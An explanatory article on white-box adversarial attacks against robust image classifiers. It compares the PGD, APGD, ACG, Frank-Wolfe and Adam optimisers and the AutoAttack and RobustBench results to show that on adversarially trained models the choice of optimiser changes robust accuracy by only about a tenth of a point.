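# Why adversarial attacks score almost the same on robust models, and what this means for choosing one

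## The attack problem and the optimisers used to solve it

An adversarial attack searches for a small change to an input that will make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. Most of the research concerns image classifiers. For example, a model that correctly labels a photograph of a deer may label it a bird after every pixel has changed by an amount too small for a viewer to notice. The altered photograph is called an adversarial example. Researchers use attacks to measure how easy a model is to fool, and they train models on the altered images to make them harder to fool.

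*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial attacks because they behave enough like linear models. A linear model multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight and adds up the products. If an attacker shifts every input by ε in whichever direction favours the wrong answer, the total moves by εmn, where m is the average absolute weight. The effect on the total therefore grows with n, even though no single input moves by more than ε.

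Researchers have since published many ways of choosing the shifts. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks, whose search methods differ a good deal. Yet on models trained to resist attack, an elaborate search often scores within a percentage point of a simple one. To explain why, we first need to state exactly what problem these methods try to solve.

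### Scores, norms and the perturbation set

A classifier takes in an image x, a list of d numbers between 0 and 1, and outputs one score, called a logit, for each class. It predicts the class with the highest logit. Much of this research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels and three colour channels, so d = 3,072. ImageNet has larger photographs in a thousand classes, and its d is commonly 150,528.

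The attacker adds a change δ, also a list of d numbers, whose size is usually measured with one of three norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute entry of δ, so a limit on it caps the change to each pixel value separately. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute entries. The perturbation set contains every change whose norm is at most ε, the attacker's budget. Under the ℓ∞ norm, this set is a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 2ε.

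Eight-bit images store each value in steps of 1/255. The usual ℓ∞ budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, which lets the attacker move every value up or down by up to eight steps; on ImageNet it is 4/255. Budgets in different norms are hard to compare at a glance. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a Euclidean distance of 8/255 × √3072 ≈ 1.74, more than three times the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) took these thresholds from earlier literature, where they were set so that no allowed change should alter the true label. They add that resistance to such small changes is necessary but not sufficient for a model to be robust.

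With the perturbation set fixed, an attack is a constrained maximisation:

max f(x + δ) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

x + δ must also remain a valid image, with every value between 0 and 1. The function f is the objective, a number that rises as the classifier comes closer to a mistake. The choice of objective matters more than the choice of optimiser. The most direct choice is the margin, which is the highest logit of a wrong class minus the logit of the right class. When the margin rises above zero, the prediction has changed and the attack has succeeded. Many attacks instead maximise cross-entropy, the loss that networks minimise in ordinary training.

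The attacker does not need to find the maximum, because any δ in the perturbation set with a positive margin is enough. An attack's optimality gap is the difference between the best objective value in the set and the value the attack reached. An attack can succeed despite a large gap. If the set contains no adversarial example, the attack fails even when the gap is zero.

Most of the attacks discussed here are white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the whole model and can compute the gradient of f, a list of d numbers giving the rate at which f rises as each pixel value increases. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs. Untargeted attacks accept any wrong class, while targeted attacks push towards a particular one. Cinà and colleagues also distinguish fixed-budget attacks, which solve the maximisation above, from minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest δ that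 changes the prediction.

### Robust models and robust accuracy

Adversarial training is the main way of making a model resistant. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a problem with two layers:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, y is the correct label of x, and L is the training loss. The inner maximisation is the attack problem again. In practice, each training step runs a short attack on a batch of images and then adjusts θ to lower the loss on the altered images. Standard training skips the inner maximisation and uses the unaltered images. A robust model has therefore been trained against many thousands of searches much like the one an evaluator will later run.

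Early results show how much training on adversarial examples can help. Goodfellow and colleagues mixed them into the training data for a network on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and its error rate under a one-step attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues reported in 2017 that their model for the harder CIFAR-10 dataset kept 46% accuracy against the strongest attacks they tried. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists a most robust CIFAR-10 model that classifies 93.6% of unaltered images correctly and 75.28% under attack at the 8/255 budget. Robust models are still less accurate on unaltered images. The 98 in that category average 87.49%, compared with 99.50% for the best standard model.

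The figure of 75.28% is a robust accuracy:

robust accuracy = 100 × (test images still classified correctly after the attack) / (all test images)

An image the model misclassifies before any attack also counts against it. CIFAR-10 evaluations normally use 10,000 test images, so each image accounts for 0.01 percentage points. ImageNet evaluations usually use a sample of 5,000, so each image accounts for 0.02 percentage points.

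Evaluators want to know a model's worst-case accuracy, which is the share of images it classifies correctly for every δ in the perturbation set. An attack gives only an upper bound on this share, because when it fails to find an adversarial example for an image, the evaluator cannot tell whether none exists or the search missed it. Croce and colleagues note that computing worst-case accuracy exactly is NP-hard (no known method solves it in reasonable time as the problem grows), even for networks with a single layer.

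Attacks give an upper bound on a model's robust accuracy. Certification methods give a lower bound, by proving for some images that no allowed change can alter the prediction. The two bounds are rarely close, because for most models the provable bound is far too low to be informative. In one exception, Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attacked an MNIST model whose makers had proved a robust accuracy of at least 93.32%. Their attacks reduced its accuracy to 93.96%, so even the best possible attack could have lowered it by at most another 0.64 points.

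Attacks are therefore easy to rank on a given model. If every change respects the budget, an attack cannot reduce the measured robust accuracy below its true value, so a lower score is always closer to the truth. It is much harder to find out how far the lowest score is above the true value.

### RobustBench and AutoAttack

Before 2020, most papers that proposed a defence also ran their own attacks on it, and many of the robust accuracies they reported turned out to be too high. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack as a fixed test that needs no tuning. It is an ensemble attack, which runs several attacks on the same images and counts an image as broken if any one of them succeeds. They tested it on 49 deterministic models from recent conference papers. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported for all but one of the models, and the difference exceeded 10 percentage points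 for 13 of them.

AutoAttack combines four attacks. Two are versions of APGD, a gradient method with an automatic step size. One maximises cross-entropy, and the other targets nine wrong classes in turn, using a margin-like objective. FAB repeatedly approximates the boundary between two classes as a flat surface and searches for the smallest change that crosses it. Square uses no gradients; it tries random changes and keeps those that improve its objective. If all four attacks fail on an image, they have used 1,900 gradient iterations on it (100 for the cross-entropy run and 900 each for targeted APGD and FAB) and 5,000 random-search queries.

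The ensemble can lower robust accuracy further than its strongest attack does, because its attacks succeed on different images. On one unusual defence in Croce and Hein's test, robust accuracy was 20.44% under Square alone, 39.99% and 32.34% under the two APGD runs, and 18.50% under the ensemble.

RobustBench is the public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack as its standard evaluation. Croce and colleagues set it up with fixed datasets and budgets, and they run the evaluation themselves rather than take the figures of the people who submit a model. The members of AutoAttack run in sequence, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. If some other attack gets a lower score on a model, the leaderboard shows that too, in a column for the best known robust accuracy. In 2021 the top CIFAR-10 entry stood at 66.58% by AutoAttack and 66.56% by the best known attack. Bunzel counts 186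 robust models across four categories:

| Dataset and norm | Budget | Models | Mean accuracy without attack | Mean robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% |

CIFAR-100 is a companion to CIFAR-10 with a hundred classes.

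The RobustBench leaderboard generally accepts only models that have non-zero gradients, give the same output every time for the same input, and contain no optimisation loop of their own. Croce and colleagues adopted these rules because defences that break them often cause gradient masking, where adversarial examples still exist but gradient attacks fail because the gradient gives them little useful direction. The rules are sensible for a benchmark, but they also select for models on which gradient methods work. This selection partly explains why gradient attacks agree on RobustBench models.

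Croce and colleagues also promised to replace AutoAttack if a new attack that needed no parameter tuning consistently beat it on a wide set of models with a similar amount of computation. According to Bunzel (2026), AutoAttack is still the standard.

### The four parts of an attack

A named attack combines four separate choices, and it helps to distinguish them before comparing attacks. The objective is the function to maximise. The optimiser is the rule that turns gradients of the objective into changes to the input. The starting point is the δ at which the search begins, and compute is the number of steps and restarts available to the attacker. Cinà and colleagues use a finer breakdown that lists the direction of each step, the update rule and the step-size schedule separately. Here, all three are part of the optimiser.

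An attack's objective and optimiser can be chosen separately. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) pairs several objectives with plain PGD, with APGD and with a two-stage search, and each pairing is a legitimate attack. This makes it easy to compare attacks carelessly. For example, AutoAttack's two APGD runs use the same optimiser but different objectives, and one run gets nine times as many iterations. If the longer run breaks more images, that isn't evidence of how well APGD works as an optimiser.

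The simplest starting point is δ = 0, the unaltered image. Attackers also start from a random point in the perturbation set, and they often restart several times from different random points and keep the best result. An attack with five restarts takes five times as much compute, so in a fair comparison the other attack also gets five restarts. Compute is easiest to count in passes through the network. Each iteration of a typical gradient attack takes one forward pass to get the scores and one backward pass to get the gradient.

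*Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* (Yamamura, Sato and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the ACG attack, uses a cleaner design. It compares ACG with APGD using the same objective, the same first starting point, the same rule for step sizes and the same 100 iterations per restart. On the model that was timed, one restart took 6 minutes 57 seconds with ACG and 6 minutes 45 seconds with APGD. The attacks differ almost only in how the optimiser chooses the direction of its next step, so the comparison can show how much the choice of optimiser matters.

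### The update rules on two pixels

The rules are easier to follow on a toy problem, where the image has two pixels and the objective f has gradient (0.9, −0.2) everywhere. Raising the first pixel by 0.01 raises f by 0.009, and lowering the second by 0.01 raises f by 0.002. The budget is ε = 0.1 in the ℓ∞ norm, so the perturbation set is a square with corners at (±0.1, ±0.1), and the search starts at its centre. In the formulas, gₖ is the gradient of f at x + δₖ, the point reached after k steps, and sign(g) replaces each positive entry of g with +1 and each negative entry with −1, leaving zeros unchanged.

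**FGSM**, the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues, takes a single step:

δ = ε · sign(g₀)

On the toy problem this gives (0.1, −0.1), a corner of the square, and f rises by 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.11, the largest increase possible within the square. When the gradient is constant, each pixel contributes to f independently, so it is best to move each one to its limit in the direction that increases f, whatever the size of its gradient entry. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that the method is exact for logistic regression, a one-layer linear classifier, but only approximate for a deep network.

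Only an ℓ∞ budget lets the attacker reach a corner, where every pixel changes by the full amount. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.1, the best change points along the gradient and is about (0.098, −0.022), for a gain of 0.092. With an ℓ1 budget of 0.1, the best change puts the whole budget on the pixel with the largest gradient entry, which gives (0.1, 0) and a gain of 0.09.

**PGD**, projected gradient descent, repeats a smaller version of the FGSM step. (In an attack it climbs, despite the name.) Its rule, in the form that Mądry and colleagues used, is

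δₖ₊₁ = P(δₖ + η · sign(gₖ))

where η is the step size and P is projection, the operation that returns any point outside the perturbation set to the nearest point inside it. For a cube, projection just clips each entry to the range from −ε to ε. Because PGD computes a new gradient after every step, it can follow an objective that bends.

With η = 0.025, the toy search visits (0.025, −0.025), (0.05, −0.05), (0.075, −0.075) and then, on the fourth step, the corner (0.1, −0.1). A fifth step would overshoot to (0.125, −0.125), and projection would bring it back to the corner. Suppose f is the margin and equals −0.1 for the unaltered image. After three steps PGD has gained 0.0825 and the margin is still −0.0175, so an attacker who stopped there would record the image as robust. The fourth step takes the margin to +0.01 and the attack succeeds, so the upper bound would be loose only because the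 attacker stopped one step early.

PGD uses the sign of the gradient because that is the direction of steepest ascent under an ℓ∞ budget. The raw gradient would reach the same point, but more slowly. With a multiplier of 0.1, its steps would be (0.09, −0.02), so the first pixel would reach its limit on the second step and the second pixel on the fifth. Under an ℓ2 budget, the usual choice is the gradient divided by its length.

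The step size is PGD's weak point. A small step may not get far enough, as noted above, and a large one can jump back and forth across a peak. Croce and Hein tried fixed steps of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε on 43 models, and ε/4 with a momentum term most often did best. They also observed that the loss under PGD soon stops rising, so running many more iterations at the same step size helps little.

**APGD**, or Auto-PGD, is their remedy. Each update has two parts:

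u = P(δₖ + ηₖ · sign(gₖ))

δₖ₊₁ = P(δₖ + 0.75 · (u − δₖ) + 0.25 · (δₖ − δₖ₋₁))

Plain PGD would move to the point u. APGD moves three quarters of the way to u and adds a quarter of its previous move as momentum. The first step has no previous move, so APGD moves straight to u.

The step size begins at 2ε, the full width of the cube. From any starting point inside, a step of that size carries each entry to its limit or beyond, so after projection the first APGD iterate is always a corner (setting aside pixels whose gradient is exactly zero). On the toy problem it is (0.1, −0.1). From then on APGD reviews its progress at fixed checkpoints. For a run of 100 iterations these fall at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each checkpoint it halves the step if either of two conditions holds:

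- fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the objective;
- the step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the best value found has not improved since.

Whenever APGD halves the step size, it also returns to the best point found so far. A run that halves the step size at each of the first seven checkpoints finishes with steps of ε/64. APGD therefore searches broadly at first and locally later, and the user chooses only the number of iterations.

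**ACG**, the auto conjugate gradient attack, keeps APGD's step schedule and its return to the best point, and changes the direction. Conjugate gradient methods come from numerical algebra, where mathematicians developed them for solving systems of linear equations. Each new direction mixes the current gradient with the previous direction. In the form that Yamamura and colleagues give for maximisation, with s₀ = g₀,

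yₖ₋₁ = gₖ₋₁ − gₖ

βₖ = ⟨−gₖ, yₖ₋₁⟩ / ⟨sₖ₋₁, yₖ₋₁⟩

sₖ = gₖ + βₖ · sₖ₋₁

δₖ₊₁ = P(δₖ + ηₖ · sign(sₖ))

The angle brackets denote the inner product, which multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The formula for β makes the new direction s perpendicular to y, the latest change in the gradient. On a bowl-shaped quadratic function with exact step lengths, choosing directions this way finds the optimum in no more steps than there are variables. This guarantee doesn't apply to an attack, because a network is not a quadratic function and ACG takes signs, projects and uses preset step sizes.

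If the gradient is constant, y is zero and the fraction for β is undefined. ACG then sets β to zero, which leaves a plain sign step, and a first step of 2ε takes it straight to the corner of the toy square. Suppose instead that the gradient has weakened to (0.6, −0.1) at the corner. PGD would stay there, since both signs are unchanged. ACG computes y = (0.3, −0.1) and β ≈ −0.66, and its new direction is about (0.010, 0.031). The second entry is now positive, so ACG moves the second pixel to +0.1, against the gradient, and f falls by 0.02 to a first approximation. The attack keeps the corner as its best point, so the move uses only one iteration. Yamamura and colleagues value the method for this wider search, which may find a higher peak elsewhere.

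Yamamura, Oe and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*, found that the absolute value of ACG's β, averaged over 10,000 images, was below 10 in some iterations and about 500 in others. When β is that large, the previous direction outweighs the new gradient, and the search continues in nearly the same direction. Their variant, ReACG, recomputes β from gradients scaled to unit length when β is large relative to the gradient, and uses the new value if it is smaller. ReACG also keeps the step size large for longer by moving the first checkpoint of a 100-iteration run from iteration 22 to iteration 43.

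**Frank-Wolfe** methods do without projection. At each iteration the attacker pretends that the objective is linear, with the current gradient, and finds the best point in the whole perturbation set for that linear function. For an ℓ∞ budget the answer is the FGSM corner. The search then moves part of the way towards it:

vₖ = ε · sign(gₖ)

δₖ₊₁ = (1 − γₖ) · δₖ + γₖ · vₖ, with γₖ = 2/(k + 2)

Each Frank-Wolfe iterate is an average of two points in the cube, so it stays in the cube, and only values outside the valid pixel range need clipping. The weight γ is 1 at k = 0, so the starting point drops out and the first iterate is the corner itself. The weights after that are 2/3, 1/2, 2/5 and so on. On the toy problem, Frank-Wolfe finishes after one step, because later iterations compute the same corner and averaging it with itself changes nothing.

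The Frank-Wolfe iterate after K steps is a weighted average of all the corners computed so far, in which the corner from step k has weight 2(k + 1)/(K(K + 1)), so recent corners count for more. A pixel whose gradient keeps the same sign throughout sits exactly at its limit, while one whose gradient changes sign ends up between its limits. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2018) brought the method to this problem in *A Frank-Wolfe Framework for Efficient and Effective Adversarial Attacks*. They valued it because these intermediate values tend to make its changes smaller than those of PGD, which collect at the boundary. Their version replaces gₖ with a running average of past gradients, and they note that FGSM is its one-step special case. Korotkova and Katrutsa (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe Methods for Constructing White-Box Adversarial Attacks*, also list the linear step for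 other norms. For ℓ2 it is the gradient rescaled to length ε, and for ℓ1 it puts the whole budget on one pixel value.

**Adam** is an optimiser that engineers mostly use for training networks, and Cinà and colleagues list it as the one inside the Carlini-Wagner attack of 2017. It has no built-in way of respecting a boundary. One solution is a change of variables: write δ = ε · tanh(w) and let Adam adjust w, which can take any value. The tanh function always lies strictly between −1 and 1, so δ can never leave the cube. With h for the gradient of f with respect to w, each iteration computes

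m ← 0.9 · m + 0.1 · h

v ← 0.999 · v + 0.001 · h²

w ← w + η · m̂ / √v̂

where m̂ and v̂ are m and v after a correction for having started at zero. (A tiny constant in the denominator, there to prevent division by zero, is left out.) Dividing by √v̂ cancels the overall size of each pixel's gradient, so Adam behaves rather like a sign method with a memory. On the toy problem with η = 0.5 both pixels move equally fast although their gradients differ by a factor of 4.5. The first pixel goes to 0.046, then 0.076, then 0.090, and the second pixel mirrors it below zero. They approach the corner without ever quite arriving, since tanh never equals 1.

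All six rules therefore move towards the same corner when the gradient is constant, but they behave differently when an entry of the gradient changes sign. Suppose a search has reached or come close to the corner (0.1, −0.1), and the gradient there is (0.6, 0.1), so the second pixel should now increase. The last column of the table gives that pixel's value one step later.

| Optimiser | First step, constant gradient | Steps to the corner | Second pixel after the sign change |
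|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | (0.1, −0.1) | 1 | −0.1 (no further step) |
| PGD, step 0.025 | (0.025, −0.025) | 4 | −0.075 |
| APGD | (0.1, −0.1) | 1 | 0.025 |
| ACG | (0.1, −0.1) | 1 | 0.1 |
| Frank-Wolfe | (0.1, −0.1) | 1 | 0.033 |
| Adam on tanh, η = 0.5 | (0.046, −0.046) | approaches only | still falling towards −0.1 |

The second pixel can now end up anywhere from −0.1 to 0.1, depending on the rule. The first pixel stays at or near 0.1 under every rule because its gradient kept its sign. Moving the second pixel across its full range changes the objective by about 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. If f is the margin, this change can affect robust accuracy only through images whose margin after the attack is within about 0.02 of zero.

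## How small the measured differences are

To measure how much an optimiser matters, an evaluator has to keep the model, the images, the objective and the number of steps fixed. Xie and colleagues did this on 29 models from the top of the RobustBench leaderboards, ten for CIFAR-10, eight for CIFAR-100 and eleven for ImageNet. Every untargeted attack had 100 steps and the usual ℓ∞ budget for its dataset. The experiments date from 2024, but all ten CIFAR-10 models were still among the top 15 entries on RobustBench in April 2026.

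### PGD against APGD

The comparison covers five objectives, including cross-entropy and the margin from the previous section. DLR, the difference of logits ratio, divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. The probability margin converts the logits into probabilities, then subtracts the right class's probability from the highest probability among the wrong classes. MIFPE is a loss designed to reduce rounding errors in the computed gradients.

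The table gives the robust accuracy, in per cent, of the ten CIFAR-10 models under two of these objectives and three stronger evaluations. CE stands for cross-entropy and PM for probability margin. PMA is the paper's own 100-step attack, and the last column gives results for an ensemble of 17 attacks. Letters distinguish models that share an architecture but differ in training.

| Model | PGD, CE | APGD, CE | PGD, PM | APGD, PM | PMA | AutoAttack | 17 attacks |
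|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RaWideResNet-70-16 | 73.98 | 73.84 | 71.76 | 71.78 | 71.10 | 71.10 | 71.00 |
| WideResNet-70-16 (a) | 73.60 | 73.45 | 71.34 | 71.39 | 70.67 | 70.70 | 70.56 |
| Mixing model | 74.96 | 74.59 | 69.49 | 69.22 | 68.43 | 68.06 | 67.07 |
| WideResNet-28-10 (a) | 70.65 | 70.53 | 68.47 | 68.33 | 67.72 | 67.75 | 67.57 |
| WideResNet-28-10 (b) | 70.31 | 70.19 | 68.10 | 68.00 | 67.33 | 67.31 | 67.20 |
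| WideResNet-70-16 (b) | 69.56 | 69.40 | 67.55 | 67.39 | 66.80 | 66.59 | 66.52 |
| WideResNet-70-16 (c) | 68.63 | 68.48 | 67.08 | 67.03 | 66.24 | 66.14 | 66.04 |
| WideResNet-70-16 (d) | 68.20 | 68.04 | 66.72 | 66.55 | 65.95 | 65.89 | 65.82 |
| WideResNet-A4 | 67.93 | 67.80 | 66.60 | 66.59 | 65.87 | 65.78 | 65.68 |
| WideResNet-106-16 | 67.64 | 67.64 | 65.46 | 65.31 | 64.69 | 64.68 | 64.52 |

On the model in the top row, APGD with cross-entropy breaks 14 more images out of 10,000 than PGD, but with the probability margin it breaks two fewer. Switching from cross-entropy to the probability margin lowers the score by more than two points with either optimiser, for reasons given in the next section.

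The results are similar for the other models and objectives. In the next table, the gap is PGD's robust accuracy minus APGD's, so a positive number means APGD was the stronger attack. The counts and averages are computed from the published scores of all 29 models.

| Objective | APGD stronger | PGD stronger | Equal | Average gap | Largest gap, either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 26 | 1 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
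| DLR | 28 | 1 | 0 | 0.13 | 1.02 (0.21 without a suspect cell) |
| Margin | 24 | 4 | 1 | 0.09 | 1.05 (0.32 without a suspect cell) |
| Probability margin | 27 | 2 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.27 |
| MIFPE | 9 | 17 | 3 | −0.12 | 1.47 |

Of the 145 gaps, 141 are 0.41 points or smaller. Two of the four exceptions are probably misprints. For the ImageNet model ConvNeXt-L, APGD with DLR scores 58.15, the same as the cross-entropy score beside it, while PGD with DLR scores 59.17. On the ten other ImageNet models, the two optimisers are never more than 0.14 points apart under DLR, so the cross-entropy score may have been copied into the DLR cell by mistake.

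The other suspect figure is 67.87, for PGD with the margin on WideResNet-A4. PGD scores lower with the margin than with DLR on the nine other CIFAR-10 models, but 0.71 higher on this one. If the true figure were 66.87, the gap to APGD would be 0.05. However, the paper's column for improvement over the best earlier objective agrees with 67.87, so a typing error would have to predate that calculation. Neither correction is confirmed. The paper has at least one other inconsistency, listing PGD with the probability margin on the top CIFAR-10 model at 71.76 in the main results and 71.16 in an appendix. One wrong digit can cause an error larger than nearly all the real gaps.

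The remaining two exceptions both involve MIFPE. In both, APGD does worse than plain PGD, by 0.51 points on WideResNet-70-16 (b) and by 1.47 points on the mixing model, which combines a robust network with a more accurate one. Xie and colleagues don't discuss this reversal, but it counts against assuming that APGD is a safe upgrade with any objective. The mixing model is also an outlier in almost every comparison below.

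With the other four objectives, APGD has the lower score in 105 of 116 comparisons. These comparisons aren't independent, because the same models and images recur under each objective, but such a lopsided count would be surprising if APGD had no advantage. I think the advantage is real, and it is about a tenth of a point.

 The next comparison gives a sense of how much of even that tenth could be noise.

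Xie and colleagues reran AutoAttack on 18 CIFAR models that the RobustBench maintainers had already tested with it. The two sets of scores differ by at most 0.04 percentage points, or four images in 10,000. Random starting points and differences in hardware could easily account for that. PGD and APGD differ by two images on the top model, which is no more than two runs of the same attack can differ.

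### ACG and Adam

An appendix to the same paper adds two optimisers that work less like PGD. One of them, the conjugate gradient attack ACG, ran for 100 steps on seven CIFAR-10 models. The row for one model repeats the mixing model's figures, presumably by mistake, which leaves six usable models. On these six, robust accuracy under ACG is within 0.13 points of that under PGD with the margin, and 0.04 to 0.11 points higher than under APGD with the margin.

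PMA beats ACG by 0.91 to 0.98 points on the six models, which Xie and colleagues present as a win for PMA. It also beats PGD with the margin by 0.89 to 1.09 points on the same models, so nearly all of its lead comes from its objective and its two-stage schedule. ACG's scores closely match those of PGD with the margin, so its wider search brought no visible benefit in a single run of 100 steps. This comparison is suggestive but not controlled, because the appendix doesn't name the objective that ACG maximised.

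Adam did clearly worse than the usual sign steps. Xie and colleagues compared the two under eight attack schemes on three CIFAR-10 and three ImageNet models, using the tanh change of variables with Adam. Adam left robust accuracy higher in all 48 comparisons. The difference ranges from 0.64 to 2.51 points for the six single-stage schemes, and from 2.14 to 6.47 points for the two schemes with two stages.

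So a poor optimiser can matter even on a robust model with a small budget. This version of Adam probably does badly partly because it reverses direction slowly. With its initial learning rate of 0.05, a pixel that has moved steadily one way for 30 steps needs roughly another 30 to return to the centre of its range. PGD with a step of ε/4 brings a pixel back from its limit in four steps. The appendix reports only one set of Adam parameters, and a better-tuned version might close much of the gap. Until someone tests one, the claim that optimisers barely differ should cover PGD, APGD and ACG, but not Adam.

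### One attack against many

If PGD and APGD agreed only because both stopped far short of the best solution, a stronger evaluation, such as AutoAttack, would give a much lower score. Xie and colleagues compare AutoAttack with a single attack, PMA. Its first 25 steps use only one term of the probability margin, either the right class's probability or the highest wrong-class probability, and the other 75 use the difference between the two. In each stage, the step size starts at 2ε and shrinks towards zero.

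Robust accuracy under PMA is at most 0.37 points higher than under AutoAttack on all 29 models, and the two scores are within 0.2 points of each other on 24 of them. PMA gives the lower score on two CIFAR-10 models and the same score on a third. It uses 100 gradient steps per image, a small fraction of the compute AutoAttack can use.

The differences are similarly small for a later single attack on weaker models. *SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that first lowers the probability of the right class and then, over several further stages, raises that of the most likely wrong class. On eight adversarially trained ResNet-34 networks, four for each CIFAR dataset, the attack breaks on average 0.25% fewer of the images than AutoAttack. The largest shortfall is 0.67 points, and on two of the networks SDM breaks more images than AutoAttack.

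Xie and colleagues then built a cascade of 17 attacks for the ten CIFAR-10 models. It starts with PMA and adds PGD and APGD with each of the objectives, targeted versions of APGD, FAB and a few others. Its final result is between 0.07 and 0.18 points below AutoAttack's on nine of the models and 0.99 points below on the mixing model.

The first five attacks account for most of the gain. The other twelve together break between zero and five more images out of 10,000 on each of the nine models, including one on the top model. But on the mixing model they break 51 more, and the count was still rising when the fifteenth attack was added.

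The paper gives the difference between one attack and seventeen as less than one point. That is true relative to AutoAttack, but AutoAttack is already an ensemble. Relative to PMA, the cascade gains 0.10 to 0.28 points on the nine models and 1.36 on the mixing model.

On nine models, the twelve extra attacks break almost no additional images, which is good evidence that gradient attacks have already found nearly every image they can break. This is weaker evidence about the true worst case, because all 17 attacks in the cascade follow gradients and would miss any adversarial example that gradients don't lead to. AutoAttack's close agreement with the cascade is more reassuring because AutoAttack includes Square, which uses no gradients.

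A much smaller combination, PMA followed by a targeted version of APGD, does almost as well. It gives a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack on all 29 models, by 0.02 to 0.15 points. Adding plain PGD with cross-entropy to PMA instead lowers robust accuracy by at most 0.03 points on any of the ten CIFAR-10 models, because PMA has already broken nearly every image that PGD breaks.

### Later re-evaluations on RobustBench

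For several years, the leaderboard's maintainers have invited outside checks using adaptive attacks, which are designed for one particular defence, and have recorded the results in the column for best known robust accuracy.

In April 2026, the CIFAR-10 leaderboard for the 8/255 budget had 98 robust models. For 82 of them, the best known score was the same as the AutoAttack score. For another 11 it was lower by 0.01 to 0.13 points, thanks to MultiTargeted, a gradient attack that aims at the wrong classes one by one. Only five entries had fallen further:

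| Model | AutoAttack | Best known | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| MixedNUTS | 70.08% | 69.71% | 0.37 |
| MeanSparse, WideResNet-94-16 | 75.28% | 73.10% | 2.18 |
| MeanSparse, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 72.08% | 68.94% | 3.14 |
| Stable Neural ODE | 71.28% | 64.20% | 7.08 |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 18.50% | 7.40% | 11.10 |

Each of the five models has an unusual component in addition to, or in place of, an ordinary adversarially trained network. Bunzel lists the larger MeanSparse model as the most robust on CIFAR-10, with 75.28%. Its score fell to 73.10% when the evaluators attacked it with APGD, the same optimiser that AutoAttack uses, but replaced the model's added operator with a smooth approximation when they computed gradients. The model now ranks second, behind a WideResNet-94-16 with 73.71%.

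RobustBench shows the same split on CIFAR-100, where 34 of 38 entries have identical scores in both columns. A MeanSparse model drops by 2.53 points and a MixedNUTS model by 0.11. The other two scores change by 0.01 and 0.06 points, both under the MALT attack. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir, 2024) introduces this attack, which gives APGD a better choice of target classes.

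If a model has the same figure in both columns, it may be that nobody has tried to beat AutoAttack on it. The leaderboard's best known column still lists 68.06% for the mixing model, 0.99 points above the 67.07% that Xie and colleagues published. That column is best read as a record of the re-evaluations that reached the maintainers.

### Three meanings of "almost identical"

So far the comparison has been between totals. Two attacks with nearly the same total may still break different images, and a small difference between totals may or may not be due to chance. "Almost identical" can therefore mean any of three things:

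- **Equal totals:** the attacks give nearly the same robust accuracy.
- **Equal coverage:** the attacks break nearly the same images.
- **No detectable difference:** the images on which the attacks disagree split so evenly that chance could explain the gap.

Liu and colleagues attacked one adversarially trained ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255, recorded which images each attack broke, and published the counts. They ran PGD and C&W, a version of the Carlini-Wagner attack held to the same budget, for 500 steps each. They ran APGD for 50 steps from each of ten starting points.

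PGD broke 56.55% of the images and C&W broke 56.28%, a difference of 0.27 points. Both attacks broke 54.71%, PGD alone broke 1.84% and C&W alone broke 1.57%. In a test set of 10,000 images, the attacks therefore disagree on 341, although their totals differ by only 27. Counting an image as broken if either attack succeeds gives a robust accuracy of 41.88%, compared with 43.45% for PGD alone.

APGD broke 57.28% of the images, 0.73 points more than PGD, so their totals are further apart. But the two attacks broke nearly all the same images. Those that only APGD broke make up 0.73% of all images, and those that only PGD broke make up less than 0.03%, at most two or three images, so adding PGD to APGD would break almost no more.

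McNemar's test is the standard way to check whether such a gap could be due to chance. It ignores the images on which both attacks succeed or both fail, since these cannot favour either attack. If the attacks were equally strong, each of the remaining images would be as likely to fall to one as to the other, like the toss of a coin. With b images broken only by the first attack and c broken only by the second, the test statistic is

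z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

When the attacks are equally strong, z lies outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 only about 5% of the time.

| Pair | Gap in totals | Broken by one attack only | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD and C&W | 0.27 points | 184 and 157 | 1.5 |
| APGD and PGD | 0.73 points | 73 and at most 3 | about 8 |

The gap between PGD and C&W could easily be due to chance, even though the two attacks give different results on hundreds of images. The gap between APGD and PGD is still less than one point, though it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

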